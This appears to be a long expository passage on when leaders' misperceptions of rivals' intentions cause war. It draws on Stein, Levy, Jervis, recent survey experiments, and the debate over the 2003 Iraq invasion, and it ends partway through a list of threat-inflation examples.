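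Enmity in Wendt's sense also exists in what both sides repeatedly do and expect, so one leader cannot end it by changing his own beliefs. If Dulles had taken office in 1953 with a kinder image of the Soviet leadership, he would still have inherited American alliances and war plans, along with Soviet officials who expected hostility from him. Wendt adds that once enough states treat one another as enemies, the system reaches a tipping point, after which states regard even newcomers as enemies because they have come to expect enmity from everyone.

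The two views therefore imply different remedies. If the trouble is a leader's mistaken belief, better intelligence might correct it. If the enmity is shared, correcting one government's belief is not enough, because the other side must also change its expectations. A president may learn from the archives that a rival was harmless twenty years ago, but he still has to deal with one that has since become hostile.

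## When a wrong belief changes the outcome

Better intelligence about a rival may not end a long enmity or even change a leader's next decision. This matters for the perception view, which holds that leaders' beliefs determine their choices. If a leader would have made the same choice with an accurate view of the rival, the error explains neither the choice nor the war that followed.

### Choices that do not depend on the rival

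In the earlier game, a security seeker gets 3 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it attacks a restrained rival, 1 if both attack, and 0 if it is caught unprepared. It therefore attacks only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack. Changing one payoff can make that belief irrelevant to its decision.

Suppose attacking a restrained rival pays 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the rival has oil fields that are easy to seize. If the rival holds back, attacking then pays 4 and holding back pays 3. If the rival attacks, attacking pays 1 and holding back pays 0. Attacking is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does, and a government will attack however much it trusts its rival.

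Now suppose the payoff for attacking a restrained rival is 2 again, but the payoff when both attack is −1 instead of 1. Holding back is then the dominant strategy, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2 against a restrained rival and 0 rather than −1 against an attacker, so even a government that is sure an attack is coming has no reason to strike first.

Making both changes at once produces the game of "chicken", named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants to attack if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will attack.

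| Attacking a restrained rival pays | War pays | Best choice if the chance of attack is 20% | Best choice if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original game) | 1 | Hold back | Attack |
| 4 | 1 | Attack | Attack |
| 2 | −1 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 4 (chicken) | −1 | Attack | Hold back |

If the true chance is 20% and the government believes it is 80%, the error causes an attack in the original game. It changes nothing in the next two games, and in chicken it prevents an attack that a well-informed government would have made. A government in the original game that puts the chance at 45% is also badly wrong, but it still holds back because its estimate has not passed 50%.

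Leaders with a dominant strategy still act on beliefs, for example about the oil fields or their own army, so the three-step argument holds. But their beliefs about the rival's intentions don't affect what they do.

### Stein's cases

In his 1982 article "When Misperception Matters", the political scientist Arthur Stein asked when such errors matter, and he gives a longer version in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). By misperception he means a wrong belief about another state's preferences, or how it ranks the possible outcomes. He does not count a wrong forecast. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. Someone who had ruled out war would have predicted the result better, but Kennedy was right that there was a risk.

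Stein's main example of an error that made no difference is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940 and 1941. He follows Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who modelled historical crises as games and called this one "deadlock". Each government most wanted the other to give in, but it preferred war to a compromise and a compromise to giving in alone, so standing firm was its best choice whatever the other did. Stein thinks President Franklin Roosevelt expected Japan to back down but would have stood firm even if he had known it would not.

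A government's surprise shows that its expectations were wrong, but not that it would have acted differently. The strength of the American reaction to the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan surprised Soviet leaders. Stein thinks they would almost certainly have invaded even if they had expected it, because they were acting for reasons of regional politics.

A state's belief about its rival can change its choice only if that choice depends on what the rival will do. Stein describes two such types of state. A *reciprocator*, like the security seeker in the original game, holds back if it expects the other side to hold back and attacks if it expects an attack. An *opportunist*, like a player of chicken, attacks if it expects the other side to give way and holds back if it expects resistance.

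Suppose one state wrongly thinks that the other has a dominant strategy, and the other sees what is coming and responds in its own interest. There are eight possible results:

| State that makes the error | State it misjudges | Result if it wrongly expects a certain attack | Result if it wrongly expects certain restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | War | Peace |
| Reciprocator | Opportunist | It attacks and the other gives way | It holds back and the other takes advantage |
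| Opportunist | Reciprocator | Peace | War |
| Opportunist | Opportunist | It gives way | It attacks and the other gives way |

Only two of the eight errors lead to a war in which both sides fight. One occurs when a reciprocator mistakes another reciprocator for a determined attacker, as in the spiral model. The other occurs when an opportunist expects a reciprocator to give way, as in the deterrence model. Stein's suggested examples of the opportunist's error are Germany's view of Britain in July 1914, North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba.

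Errors can also prevent wars. Stein argues that if the United States was not prepared to fight over Cuba, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles because it wrongly believed that the Americans would stand firm.

Stein's idea of avoiding conflict includes cases in which one side gives way. He suggests that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, was a reciprocator at Munich in 1938 who believed Hitler's assurance that he would make no more demands. The error prevented a war that year, but a larger one began less than twelve months later. So whether an error kept the peace can depend on how long afterwards we look.

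The opposite mistake is to think that a rival's choice depends on yours when it does not. Suppose the south is playing chicken, but the north's dominant strategy is to attack. If the south knows this, it holds back and gets 0. If it thinks the north is also playing chicken, it may attack, hoping to make the north back down, and get −1. Stein attributes such a war to both the error and the south's stubbornness, because the south could have given way once the north's determination became clear.

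Both sides may also be wrong about each other at once. If both have dominant strategies, their errors change nothing. If neither does but each thinks the other does, both are likely to defer, which helps them avoid a clash. The danger arises when only one side has a dominant strategy and each assumes that the other is like itself. The determined side sees no need to make its position clear, while the other tries to get its way by moving first. This move seems to confirm the determined side's belief that its opponent was determined all along.

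### Why a misjudged state wants to be understood

A state has no reason to hide its preferences when misjudging them leads to war. A reciprocator does not want another reciprocator to mistake it for an aggressor, or an opportunist to think it will surrender. Deception benefits a state when the other side gives way without a fight, as it did to Hitler at Munich. If a rival wrongly fears a reciprocator, the reciprocator should therefore try to correct that belief, provided it can find a signal the rival will trust, such as Kydd's costly signals.

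Misperception is also less likely to matter when states take turns, because a state that reciprocates can respond to what its rival just did without guessing at the rival's preferences. Stein argues that an error then matters only if the state's choice depends on the rival's next move, and if that move will differ from what the rival did before. In his account, Soviet leaders had seen the United States accept the Berlin Wall in 1961 and wrongly expected it to accept missiles in Cuba a year later.

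Stein also examined the nine games into which Snyder and Diesing sorted their historical crises. He assumed that each government knows its own preferences and knows that these nine games are the only possibilities. One government never needs to judge the other correctly, because it has the same dominant strategy in any games it might confuse. If the other government wrongly thinks its opponent is certain to stand firm, it gives way when it might have got more, which makes war less likely. Stein found that errors made conflict worse only between allies, as when a weaker ally tries to lead a stronger one and loses its protection.

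This result depends on which games are included. None of the nine includes a reciprocator, such as the security seeker in the original game, although both errors in the table that led to war involve misjudging one. If such states are common, the nine games understate how often misperception causes war.

### Levy's reply

A year after Stein's article, Levy objected that its payoffs do not separate intentions from capabilities. The value of a war to a government depends on how much it wants the prize, its chance of winning, and the cost of fighting. Suppose a government values a province at 10 and expects a war to cost 4. If its chance of winning is 50%, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, as in the original game. If a weaker army cuts that chance to 30%, war is worth −1 and holding back becomes the dominant strategy, just as it could if the government valued the province less.

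The example also shows an error that Stein's matrices leave out. He assumes that a government knows its own preferences, although he accepts that these reflect its assessment of capabilities. A government that thinks its chance of winning is 50% when it is 30% has misjudged what war is worth to it. This false belief about military strength, rather than about its rival's intentions, may lead it to attack out of fear when it would have done better to hold back whatever its rival did.

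Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* therefore treats the two kinds of error separately, and traces at least one route to war from each:

| What leaders misjudge | How they misjudge it | Routes to war |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary's capabilities | Too weak | They expect a quick victory and attack |
| An adversary's capabilities | Too strong | They build up arms and start an arms race, or make concessions that encourage the adversary |
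| An adversary's intentions | Too hostile | They enter a spiral or strike first |
| An adversary's intentions | Not hostile or determined enough | They make threats that the adversary resists, or fail to prepare |
| A third state's response | They expect it to stay out | They attack in the belief that the war will remain local |
| A third state's response | They expect it to help them | They take risks that they would not have taken alone |

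Opposite errors can lead to war, so a historian who looks for a misperception before a war will usually find one that fits. Levy thinks exaggerating an adversary's hostility is the most common error. But he considers three others more likely to cause war: overconfidence in one's own forces, underestimating the chance that a third state will intervene, and underestimating the cost of fighting. Of these three, only the error about intervention is partly about intentions, and those are the third state's rather than the adversary's.

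Leaders can overestimate their chances of winning a war without reasoning badly. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a study of secret alliances by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub. If two rivals each have an ally that the other does not know about, both may expect to win, even if each judged its chances sensibly from what it knew.

Levy also disputes how much follows from Stein's conclusion that misperception creates conflict only in a narrow range of situations. Stein worked out which combinations of preferences allow an error to cause a war, but not how often those combinations occur. Only two of the eight errors in the first table lead to war, but if six out of ten crises involved one of those two, misperception would be a very common cause of war.

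Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, accepts that a state may avoid war because it does not realise how insecure it is, but holds that misperceptions more often raise the risk of war. Most of his examples are countries that went to war, such as Germany before both world wars. Stein warns against judging the effect of misperception from such cases alone, because crises that ended peacefully may have involved just as many errors. Jervis adds that scholars know little about how accurately friendly states perceive each other. He suspects these states get along more because of routine and constraint than because they understand each other well.

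### When an error counts as a cause

To show that an error caused a decision, we have to say what the leaders would have done without it. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sets out rules for judging claims of this kind. Together with Stein's analysis and Levy's earlier article, they suggest a checklist. A misjudged intention helps to explain a *decision* if:

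1. **The belief was false when the leaders held it.** If a government correctly sees its neighbour as peaceful and therefore does not arm, its weakness may later tempt the neighbour to attack. The attack does not prove that the original belief was wrong, so we need to date both the belief and the facts. Some leaders also have no settled plan, and in that case the mistake is to see one.
2. **The leaders really held it.** Jervis notes that some leaders begin without clear perceptions and develop them to match what they have already done. Evidence from before the decision, in private papers, is therefore worth more than speeches made afterwards.
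3. **A correct belief would have led them to choose differently, given what they wanted.** This fails if they had a dominant strategy, or if the error was too small to carry them past the point at which their choice would change.
4. **We can imagine the correction without changing much else.** Jervis cites a historian's remark that, during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, even the most anti-Russian member of the British cabinet would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. This is a small change. Giving the cabinet a different outlook on the world would alter much more than one belief. McCalla, in *Uncertain Perceptions*, finds that the flexibility of a decision-maker's worldview is the most important influence on misperception, so a rigid minister might have dismissed the telegrams as a trick.

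The error helps to explain a *war* if it meets these conditions and three more:

5. **The rival would not have started the war anyway.** The appeasers' error fails here if Hitler was determined to fight.
6. **The same war would not have come about by another route.** Some historians think that the First World War would have happened even if the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 had failed. It is safer to make claims about the near future, because each added step is another chance to be wrong. If a prediction depends on five steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all five happen is only 33%.
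7. **The error was not merely a symptom.** A bitter dispute over territory may cause a government both to exaggerate its neighbour's hostility and to strike first. The exaggeration would then come before the war without causing it.

An error that meets all seven conditions need not be the most important cause of a war. Defeat also does not prove that a government misjudged anything. One study that Levy cites found that the side that started the war lost 30 to 35% of wars between states since 1816. If every attacker had correctly estimated its chance of winning at two in three, about a third would still have lost.

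Germany's belief that Britain would stay neutral in July 1914 shows how hard these conditions are to apply. The first condition is uncertain because the British cabinet remained divided until the beginning of August. The third is disputed. Stein thinks Germany was perhaps an opportunist that a clear British commitment might have deterred. Jervis thinks Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known it would have to fight Britain, France and Russia together. They disagree about what Germany wanted, so we would have to know its real intentions to tell whether its misperception mattered.

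Jervis thinks a different error mattered more. All the participants expected a short war, and he believes the rulers of Germany, Austria and Russia would have made concessions rather than join a general war if they had known what it would bring. In that sense he is willing to say that misperception caused the First World War. But the participants were wrong about how the fighting would go, which Stein would call a miscalculation, and understanding one another's intentions perfectly would not have corrected that error.

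## How accurately leaders and publics judge intentions

A misjudged intention can change a decision or start a war. How much this matters in practice depends on how often governments misjudge one another. Their accuracy in judging intentions matters mainly for explaining decisions, but it also affects what a government should try to change in a rival, since a rival that already understands the government's aims does not need reassurance.

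### Seeing what one expects

In 1968 Jervis proposed several hypotheses about how decision-makers misread other states. The first is that they fit new information into theories they already hold, so they tend to see what they expect. He drew partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. After identifying one odd card, they recognised others much more quickly.

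European statesmen made a similar mistake about Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. After the Franco-Prussian War ended in 1871, he mainly wanted to keep things as they were, but for at least ten years most of these statesmen believed he had aggressive plans. Jervis points out that the manoeuvres Bismarck used to keep the peace looked much like those he had used to prepare for war.

Relying on an existing view can be rational. Suppose two governments see the same neighbour cut its army, and both think a peaceful state is three times as likely to do this as a hostile one. If one was 90% sure that the neighbour was hostile and the other was 50% sure, they should now be 75% and 25% sure. They still disagree, although both have reasoned correctly.

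Leaders go wrong when they count the same belief twice. A government may read an ambiguous naval exercise as hostile only because it expects hostility, then cite the exercise as further proof and grow more confident, although it has learned nothing new. Jervis warned that many events give leaders' images of other states less independent support than leaders realise.

He also thought that people are more often too slow to change their minds than too quick. Scientists have the same problem. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He thought this was unreasonable, so he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. The star was the planet Neptune, and he missed the discovery. But an astronomer who investigated every such discrepancy would have wasted most of his time on faulty measurements.

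Jervis's eighth hypothesis is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, and others think it is safer to assume the worst. Training may strengthen this tendency. In an experiment Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, though nobody could say which group saw them more accurately.

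We cannot test this hypothesis only by looking at what governments do, because a government may arm against a neighbour it thinks is probably peaceful. Jervis doubted that leaders would always gain by correcting the bias, because a needless arms race may do less harm than trusting an aggressor.

Leaders also tend to see other governments as more united and centrally directed than they are. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each could therefore see a policy as hostile when the other government meant it to be friendly.

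Another of the hypotheses is that leaders tend to assume their own peaceful aims are obvious. This habit makes these errors worse, because it leads them to explain a rival's new weapons by ambition rather than fear.

### American and Chinese publics

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, reports survey experiments in China and the United States. The experiments used two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii, according to Abbe's US Army War College monograph *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026). Respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions.

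If Americans think a US naval patrol is defensive and Chinese people think the same patrol is offensive, at least one public is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The harsher judgment may be the more accurate one.

The researchers also asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation. This made Americans more willing to respond in kind to a conciliatory move, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after such a move, which they saw as a sign of weakness. When people who already think a rival is aggressive try to see its point of view, they may imagine an aggressor's thoughts.

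The data come from 2016, and American opinion has changed since then. According to Abbe, the share of Americans who call China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. By 2026, 27% viewed China favourably, up from 14% in 2023, but 71% still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe suspects that Americans may now respond more like the Chinese did.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to calm such fears: states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and each side's moves alarm the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. However, a few sentences in a questionnaire are a weak treatment compared with years of arms inspections or a withdrawal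 of troops.

Trying to see the other side's point of view has worked better in some settings. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, some of the 6,292 respondents read prompts to consider another country's perspective. The prompts modestly increased support for cooperating with China or India on climate change or nuclear weapons, but only among people with weak party loyalties. Abbe also describes a simulated arms race among Canadians, in which pairs reached more peaceful outcomes when both partners were good at seeing the other's point of view. Empathy, meaning sharing the other person's feelings, was linked to less peaceful outcomes.

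### Guessing why others are afraid

These experiments measure what people prefer to do after trying to understand a rival, but not whether they understood it. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested understanding directly with 839 Americans. Half rated how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration, and how much each of nine possible harms, such as bodily injury or financial loss, explained their concern. The other half guessed how people who were worried about the issue would rate the same harms.

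Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if a worried person could plausibly have given the same set of answers, and compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers. Participants who also thought the issue was dangerous did much better than chance. Those who did not were often less accurate than random answers, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They had apparently tried to understand the worried people but held wrong beliefs about them.

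People who shared the belief that the issue was dangerous had two to three times the odds of guessing accurately, even after Landau-Wells controlled for party and ideology. Thinking first about how worried people felt made no significant difference.

This task is harder for leaders in a security dilemma. They have to work out why a rival fears them when they don't see themselves as dangerous, and the rival may be trying to mislead them. Landau-Wells's participants had no opponent and nothing at stake. But leaders also have more information and much stronger reasons to judge correctly, so her results are a baseline rather than a measure of how governments perform.

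### Power and fear

In 1952, Wolfers asked why some weak and exposed nations felt more secure than the United States. In a survey experiment in July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that there was a 10% chance that the neighbour would eventually attack with nuclear weapons. Some also read that their country was much more powerful and had a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour's nuclear sites. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike on the sites had a 10% chance of success.

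Those who led the stronger country rated the neighbour about a quarter of a point more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10. Power had a larger effect on people who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

In May 2024, 1,434 Americans took part in a similar experiment, and some of them played the leader of a country much weaker than its neighbour. Leaders of the strong country believed more strongly than leaders of the weak one that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They also supported attacking the neighbour's nuclear sites more, by about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

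Both experiments set the level of danger in advance, which historians cannot do. But they also give the stronger country a much better chance of a successful strike, which could explain much of the extra support for attacking even if nobody was more afraid. The rise in perceived threat is harder to explain this way, but it is small. The experiments rest on the idea that people who feel powerful rely more on instinct and existing beliefs because they have less need to pay attention to others. This resembles Deutsch's description of power as being able to get by without learning.

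Similarly, in a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators and business people, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This held after accounting for ruling-party membership, but national pride could have produced both opinions.

Some evidence also comes from American officials' private writing during the Cold War. In 300 volumes of their foreign policy documents, words for American strength are more closely associated with words for a Soviet or Chinese threat than words for American weakness are. The officials may also have been exaggerating threats to win resources.

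Hurried decisions may have a similar effect. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy combine a time-pressure experiment with a survey, an analysis of Cold War texts and a study of Ronald Reagan. They find that intuition favours retaliating and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. If so, leaders are most likely to treat a rival as an aggressor in a crisis, when they have the least time to check its intentions.

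### Do officials judge better?

Most of these experiments involve ordinary people, who do not decide whether to go to war. Kertzer compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 pairs of experimental treatments. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many differences in their attitudes came from the makeup of the two groups rather than from elites' expertise.

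Consulting advisers may not correct a leader's mistakes. Kertzer and three colleagues found in 2022 that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour aggressive choices. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two others found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less when new information arrived. Resolve is only one part of intention, since a state may be determined to defend itself without wanting to attack anyone. But groups that are slow to revise a first impression will also be slow to respond to a costly signal.

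Jervis recommended appointing people to argue for unpopular views. He thought the attack on Pearl Harbor might have surprised the American government less if someone in 1941 had been assigned to prove that Japan would attack it. In 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches rode high in the water on their way to Cuba, a sign that their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought only someone trying to show that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this and realise that the cargo was probably missiles. Officials who search this hard for hidden threats will also raise more false alarms, so the government still has to decide which warnings to believe.

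Foreign policy elites misjudge even their own public, whose opinions are much easier to check than a rival's plans. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and four colleagues, uses seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they relied on a stereotype of the public rather than because they assumed it shared their views. Better access to information therefore does not always correct a mistaken image.

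### What leaders and intelligence services look at

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) used historical records to study which signs leaders relied on when they judged a real adversary, something surveys can't show. The three cases were the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view of it as the Cold War ended, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

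Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare three explanations of how observers infer an adversary's intentions. According to the *capabilities thesis*, they rely on its armed forces. According to the *behaviour thesis*, they rely on its actions, especially ones that would be hard to fake. According to the *selective attention thesis*, the signs observers notice depend on who they are and what their organisation is used to measuring. Yarhi-Milo found strong support for the selective attention thesis and mixed support for the other two.

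In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* about her later book, Yarhi-Milo contends that leaders rely heavily on vivid information, such as one-on-one meetings, and often ignore their own experts. Intelligence analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability. Structural realists advise governments to do roughly what the analysts do, but leaders apparently pay more attention to personal impressions.

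Vivid personal impressions can mislead leaders or inform them. Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he could rely on his word. Reagan met Gorbachev several times and came to trust him, with much better reason. Analysts who judged Moscow by its arsenal in the late 1980s would have had trouble seeing that its intentions had changed, because most of the warheads were still there. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore needs to know who is judging it. Withdrawing a tank division may reassure the rival's analysts but not its president, who may give more weight to a personal slight.

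Oren argues that a leader's sense of danger comes and goes. If so, archives may mislead, because they usually record what a leader thought at particular moments. He analyses how leaders from different countries and periods described dangers, adapting a framework that the linguist Ray Jackendoff developed for the experience of language. Oren thinks a particular experience of danger can change what a leader believes about that danger.

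Suppose a president usually puts the chance of attack at 5%, raises it to 30% on the night of a false radar alarm, and is back at 5% a week later. His average estimate over the year may be quite accurate, but if he mobilised the army that night, only the 30% estimate explains why. Oren hopes that leaders who understand such changes, a skill he calls "danger literacy", will respond more carefully. He describes the experience of danger but does not measure whether it makes leaders' judgments less accurate.

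### When nobody can check the answer

We can call a perception wrong only if we know what the other side intended, and sometimes it had not decided. We could in principle compare a government's estimates of how likely its rivals were to attack with how often they did, but governments seldom write down numerical estimates, and each faces only a few serious rivals.

Leaders can also misjudge a state's intentions because its government is divided. In 1918 the Allies thought Japan was prepared to intervene in Siberia without American consent. According to Jervis, this was partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who favoured the idea but was in the minority. The ambassadors may have understood Motono's views correctly and still misjudged what Japan was prepared to do.

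The same difficulty affects the surveys of Americans and Chinese. Scholars usually interpret the results as evidence of a security dilemma, which assumes that both countries mainly want to defend themselves. APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, a commentary from an Asia-Pacific policy network, questions whether either country's intentions are defensive and argues that officials on both sides do not control the violent forces they are manipulating. If that is right, some of the suspicion in the surveys is accurate, and officials who sincerely say they want only defence may not be able to keep their word.

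In 1968 Jervis used the British Foreign Office before the First World War as an example of professionals who overestimated German aggressiveness. He later became unsure what Germany had wanted, so it is unclear whether the officials did overestimate it.

Rosato (2014) argues that a great power's behaviour does not reliably reveal its intentions. His argument is strongest where peaceful and aggressive states tend to act alike. Suppose 80% of peaceful powers and 60% of aggressive ones would sign an arms treaty. A government that thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive should raise its estimate that the rival is peaceful from 50% to only 57% when the rival signs.

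Some actions are more informative. Suppose 20% of peaceful powers but only 1% of aggressive ones would give up a valuable military position. Seeing a rival do this should raise the estimated chance that it is peaceful from 50% to about 95%. This is in effect Kydd's answer to Rosato, and Kydd's best example is Gorbachev's withdrawal from eastern Europe. Another answer is that governments don't need certainty. If one rival has a 30% chance of being an aggressor and another has a 3% chance, it makes sense for a government to treat them differently, even though both might attack.

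Rosato can reply that a 3% chance is still too high when a mistake could destroy the country, and that even a correct judgment can soon be out of date because leaders lose power, as Gorbachev had by the end of 1991. This reply is strong for long-term plans, such as building a navy over twenty years, but weaker for decisions that depend on what a rival will do next month.

If intentions are as hard to know as Rosato says, historians will also struggle to say how often leaders misjudged them, because any estimate requires identifying which states were really peaceful. Rosato's 2026 claim that great powers are always under the security dilemma avoids this problem because it depends on uncertainty rather than on which states were peaceful.

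### Counting errors

Stein's warning against studying only cases that ended in war also applies to estimating how often governments misjudge their rivals, since errors are likely to be more common in those cases. Suppose governments make 1,000 judgments about rivals, and 100 of them are wrong. If war follows 20% of the wrong judgments and 1% of the correct ones, 20 wars follow an error and 9 follow a correct judgment. A historian who studied only those 29 wars would find an error before 69% of them, although only 10% of all the judgments were wrong.

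False alarms are harder to detect than misplaced trust. A government that trusts an aggressor usually discovers its mistake when the aggressor attacks, but one that arms against a harmless neighbour may never discover its mistake, because it can credit its weapons for the lack of an attack. Known cases may therefore exaggerate how often governments misjudge rivals, while understating the share of errors that are false alarms. Jervis based his view that leaders overestimate hostility on his impression that history contains more such cases than cases of leaders lulled by an aggressor. He may well be right, but counting only the errors that historians have noticed cannot confirm it.

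Surveys also tend to focus on rivals whose relations are already bad, such as the United States and China. A fairer test would compare what each government believed with what the other was planning, using randomly chosen pairs of states and including quiet years between friendly neighbours. Records for this are scarce, because officials write more about countries that worry them. The American documents from the Cold War cover quiet periods as well as crises, but the editors chose them to record major decisions.

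## Telling real fear from a pretext: Iraq, Ukraine and Iran

Counting misjudgments is harder still because governments do not always believe the threats they announce, and outsiders cannot see what leaders think. A threat is a *pretext* if leaders announce it without believing in it, or believe in it but act for some other reason. The distinction matters mainly for explaining decisions. A more accurate view of its rival might have stopped a government that was really afraid from attacking, but a government using a pretext might only have looked for another excuse.

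The two kinds of pretext call for different evidence. A police officer who knows that a gun is a toy and shoots anyway is lying if he says he was in danger. An officer who takes the toy for a real gun, but shoots because of an old quarrel, is honest about what he believed but hides his reason for shooting. We can show that the first officer lied by finding out what he believed. For the second, we have to work out what he would have done if the other man had been holding nothing. This is the same kind of counterfactual question as in the earlier checklist for calling an error a cause.

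### Four tests of sincerity

A frightened government and a scheming one will both announce a threat, so the announcement tells us very little. Other evidence can help:

| Evidence | What we would expect if the fear is real | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Private records | Leaders describe the same danger in private as in public | Officials may write with later readers in mind |
| Similar threats | Leaders react alike to states that pose about the same danger | One rival may be much easier to attack than another |
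| Timing | Alarm rises when the danger or the evidence for it grows, and before the decision to act | A shock elsewhere can make leaders reassess a rival that has not changed |
| Contrary evidence | Reassuring news makes leaders reconsider | Sincere leaders also cling to their beliefs |

Ignoring contrary evidence is only weak evidence that a leader is lying. Suppose that 60% of sincere governments would attack even after inspectors cleared their rival, and that 95% of governments using a pretext would. If we are initially 50% sure that a government is sincere, our estimate should fall only to about 39% if it attacks anyway and rise to about 89% if it calls off the attack.

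### What Saddam Hussein was hiding

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological or nuclear). He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after losing the Gulf War of 1991 he promised to hand over what he had left. According to Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Iraq hid some weapons from United Nations inspectors, who caught it lying, and Saddam then had officials destroy the rest in secret without documenting it. His government challenged the inspectors to prove that it still had any. By the end of the 1990s it had none, but it couldn't prove this.

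Many people still believe that Saddam deliberately left doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction, but Helfont reports that scholars have found no evidence of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. After his capture, Saddam told his FBI interrogator that he feared an Iranian invasion, and the interrogator concluded that he had kept up the uncertainty to deter Iran. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt" but later withdrew his account. Baliga and Sjöström's suggestion that Saddam gained from secrecy rests on the same idea. Saddam denied having the weapons to his own officials as well as in public, telling them at a closed meeting in the late 1990s, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

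Saddam Hussein had other reasons to obstruct the inspectors. The Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons, also protected him from coups. To show that the deception was over, he would have had to open that agency to inspectors, and American intelligence had infiltrated the inspections while working to overthrow him.

Cooperation also brought Saddam little. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that further revelations made the UN unlikely to lift its sanctions, but that continued denial also kept them in place. Suppose Saddam valued an end to sanctions at 100 and the secrecy of his security service at 30. If full cooperation would expose the service and had a 10% chance of ending the sanctions, its expected value to him was 10 − 30 = −20, so he would refuse even if he had no weapons to hide. American analysts saw the refusal and inferred that he had weapons.

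Iraq's honest compliance sometimes looked like guilt. Before one UN inspection, Americans intercepted messages in which Iraqi officials ordered a site clean-up, and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited such intercepts to the UN in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. According to Helfont, the Iraqis feared that inspectors would find traces of a programme that had ended long before.

### Whether Washington believed its case

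Scholars disagree about whether real fear led the United States to invade Iraq. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two camps. The "security school", which includes Melvyn Leffler and Robert Jervis, thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the Bush administration so afraid of another disaster that it would no longer tolerate a hostile dictator who might arm terrorists. The "hegemony school", which includes Ahsan Butt, thinks the administration used Iraq's weapons as a pretext for a war to preserve American dominance. The first camp generally believes officials' stated motives unless something contradicts them, while the second points out that officials have good reason to hide embarrassing motives.

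The case for inflation is strongest on nuclear weapons and al-Qaeda. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four marks of threat inflation:

- claims that disinterested experts would not consider plausible;
- worst-case claims on several questions that have little to do with one another;
- double standards in weighing intelligence;
- circular reasoning.

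He finds all four in the administration's case. For example, officials treated Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. This is an extreme form of the double counting Jervis warned against.

A run of worst-case claims is suspicious because honest analysts who judged each question separately would seldom produce one. If they had a one-in-four chance of choosing the worst case on each of four unrelated questions, they would choose it on all four only once in 256 times. But a sincere bias could produce the same pattern, since anyone who already thought Saddam was uniquely evil would lean towards the worst case on every question.

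Kaufmann's individual examples are more damaging:

- In September 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney called credible a report that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The FBI and the CIA had already concluded that the meeting never took place.
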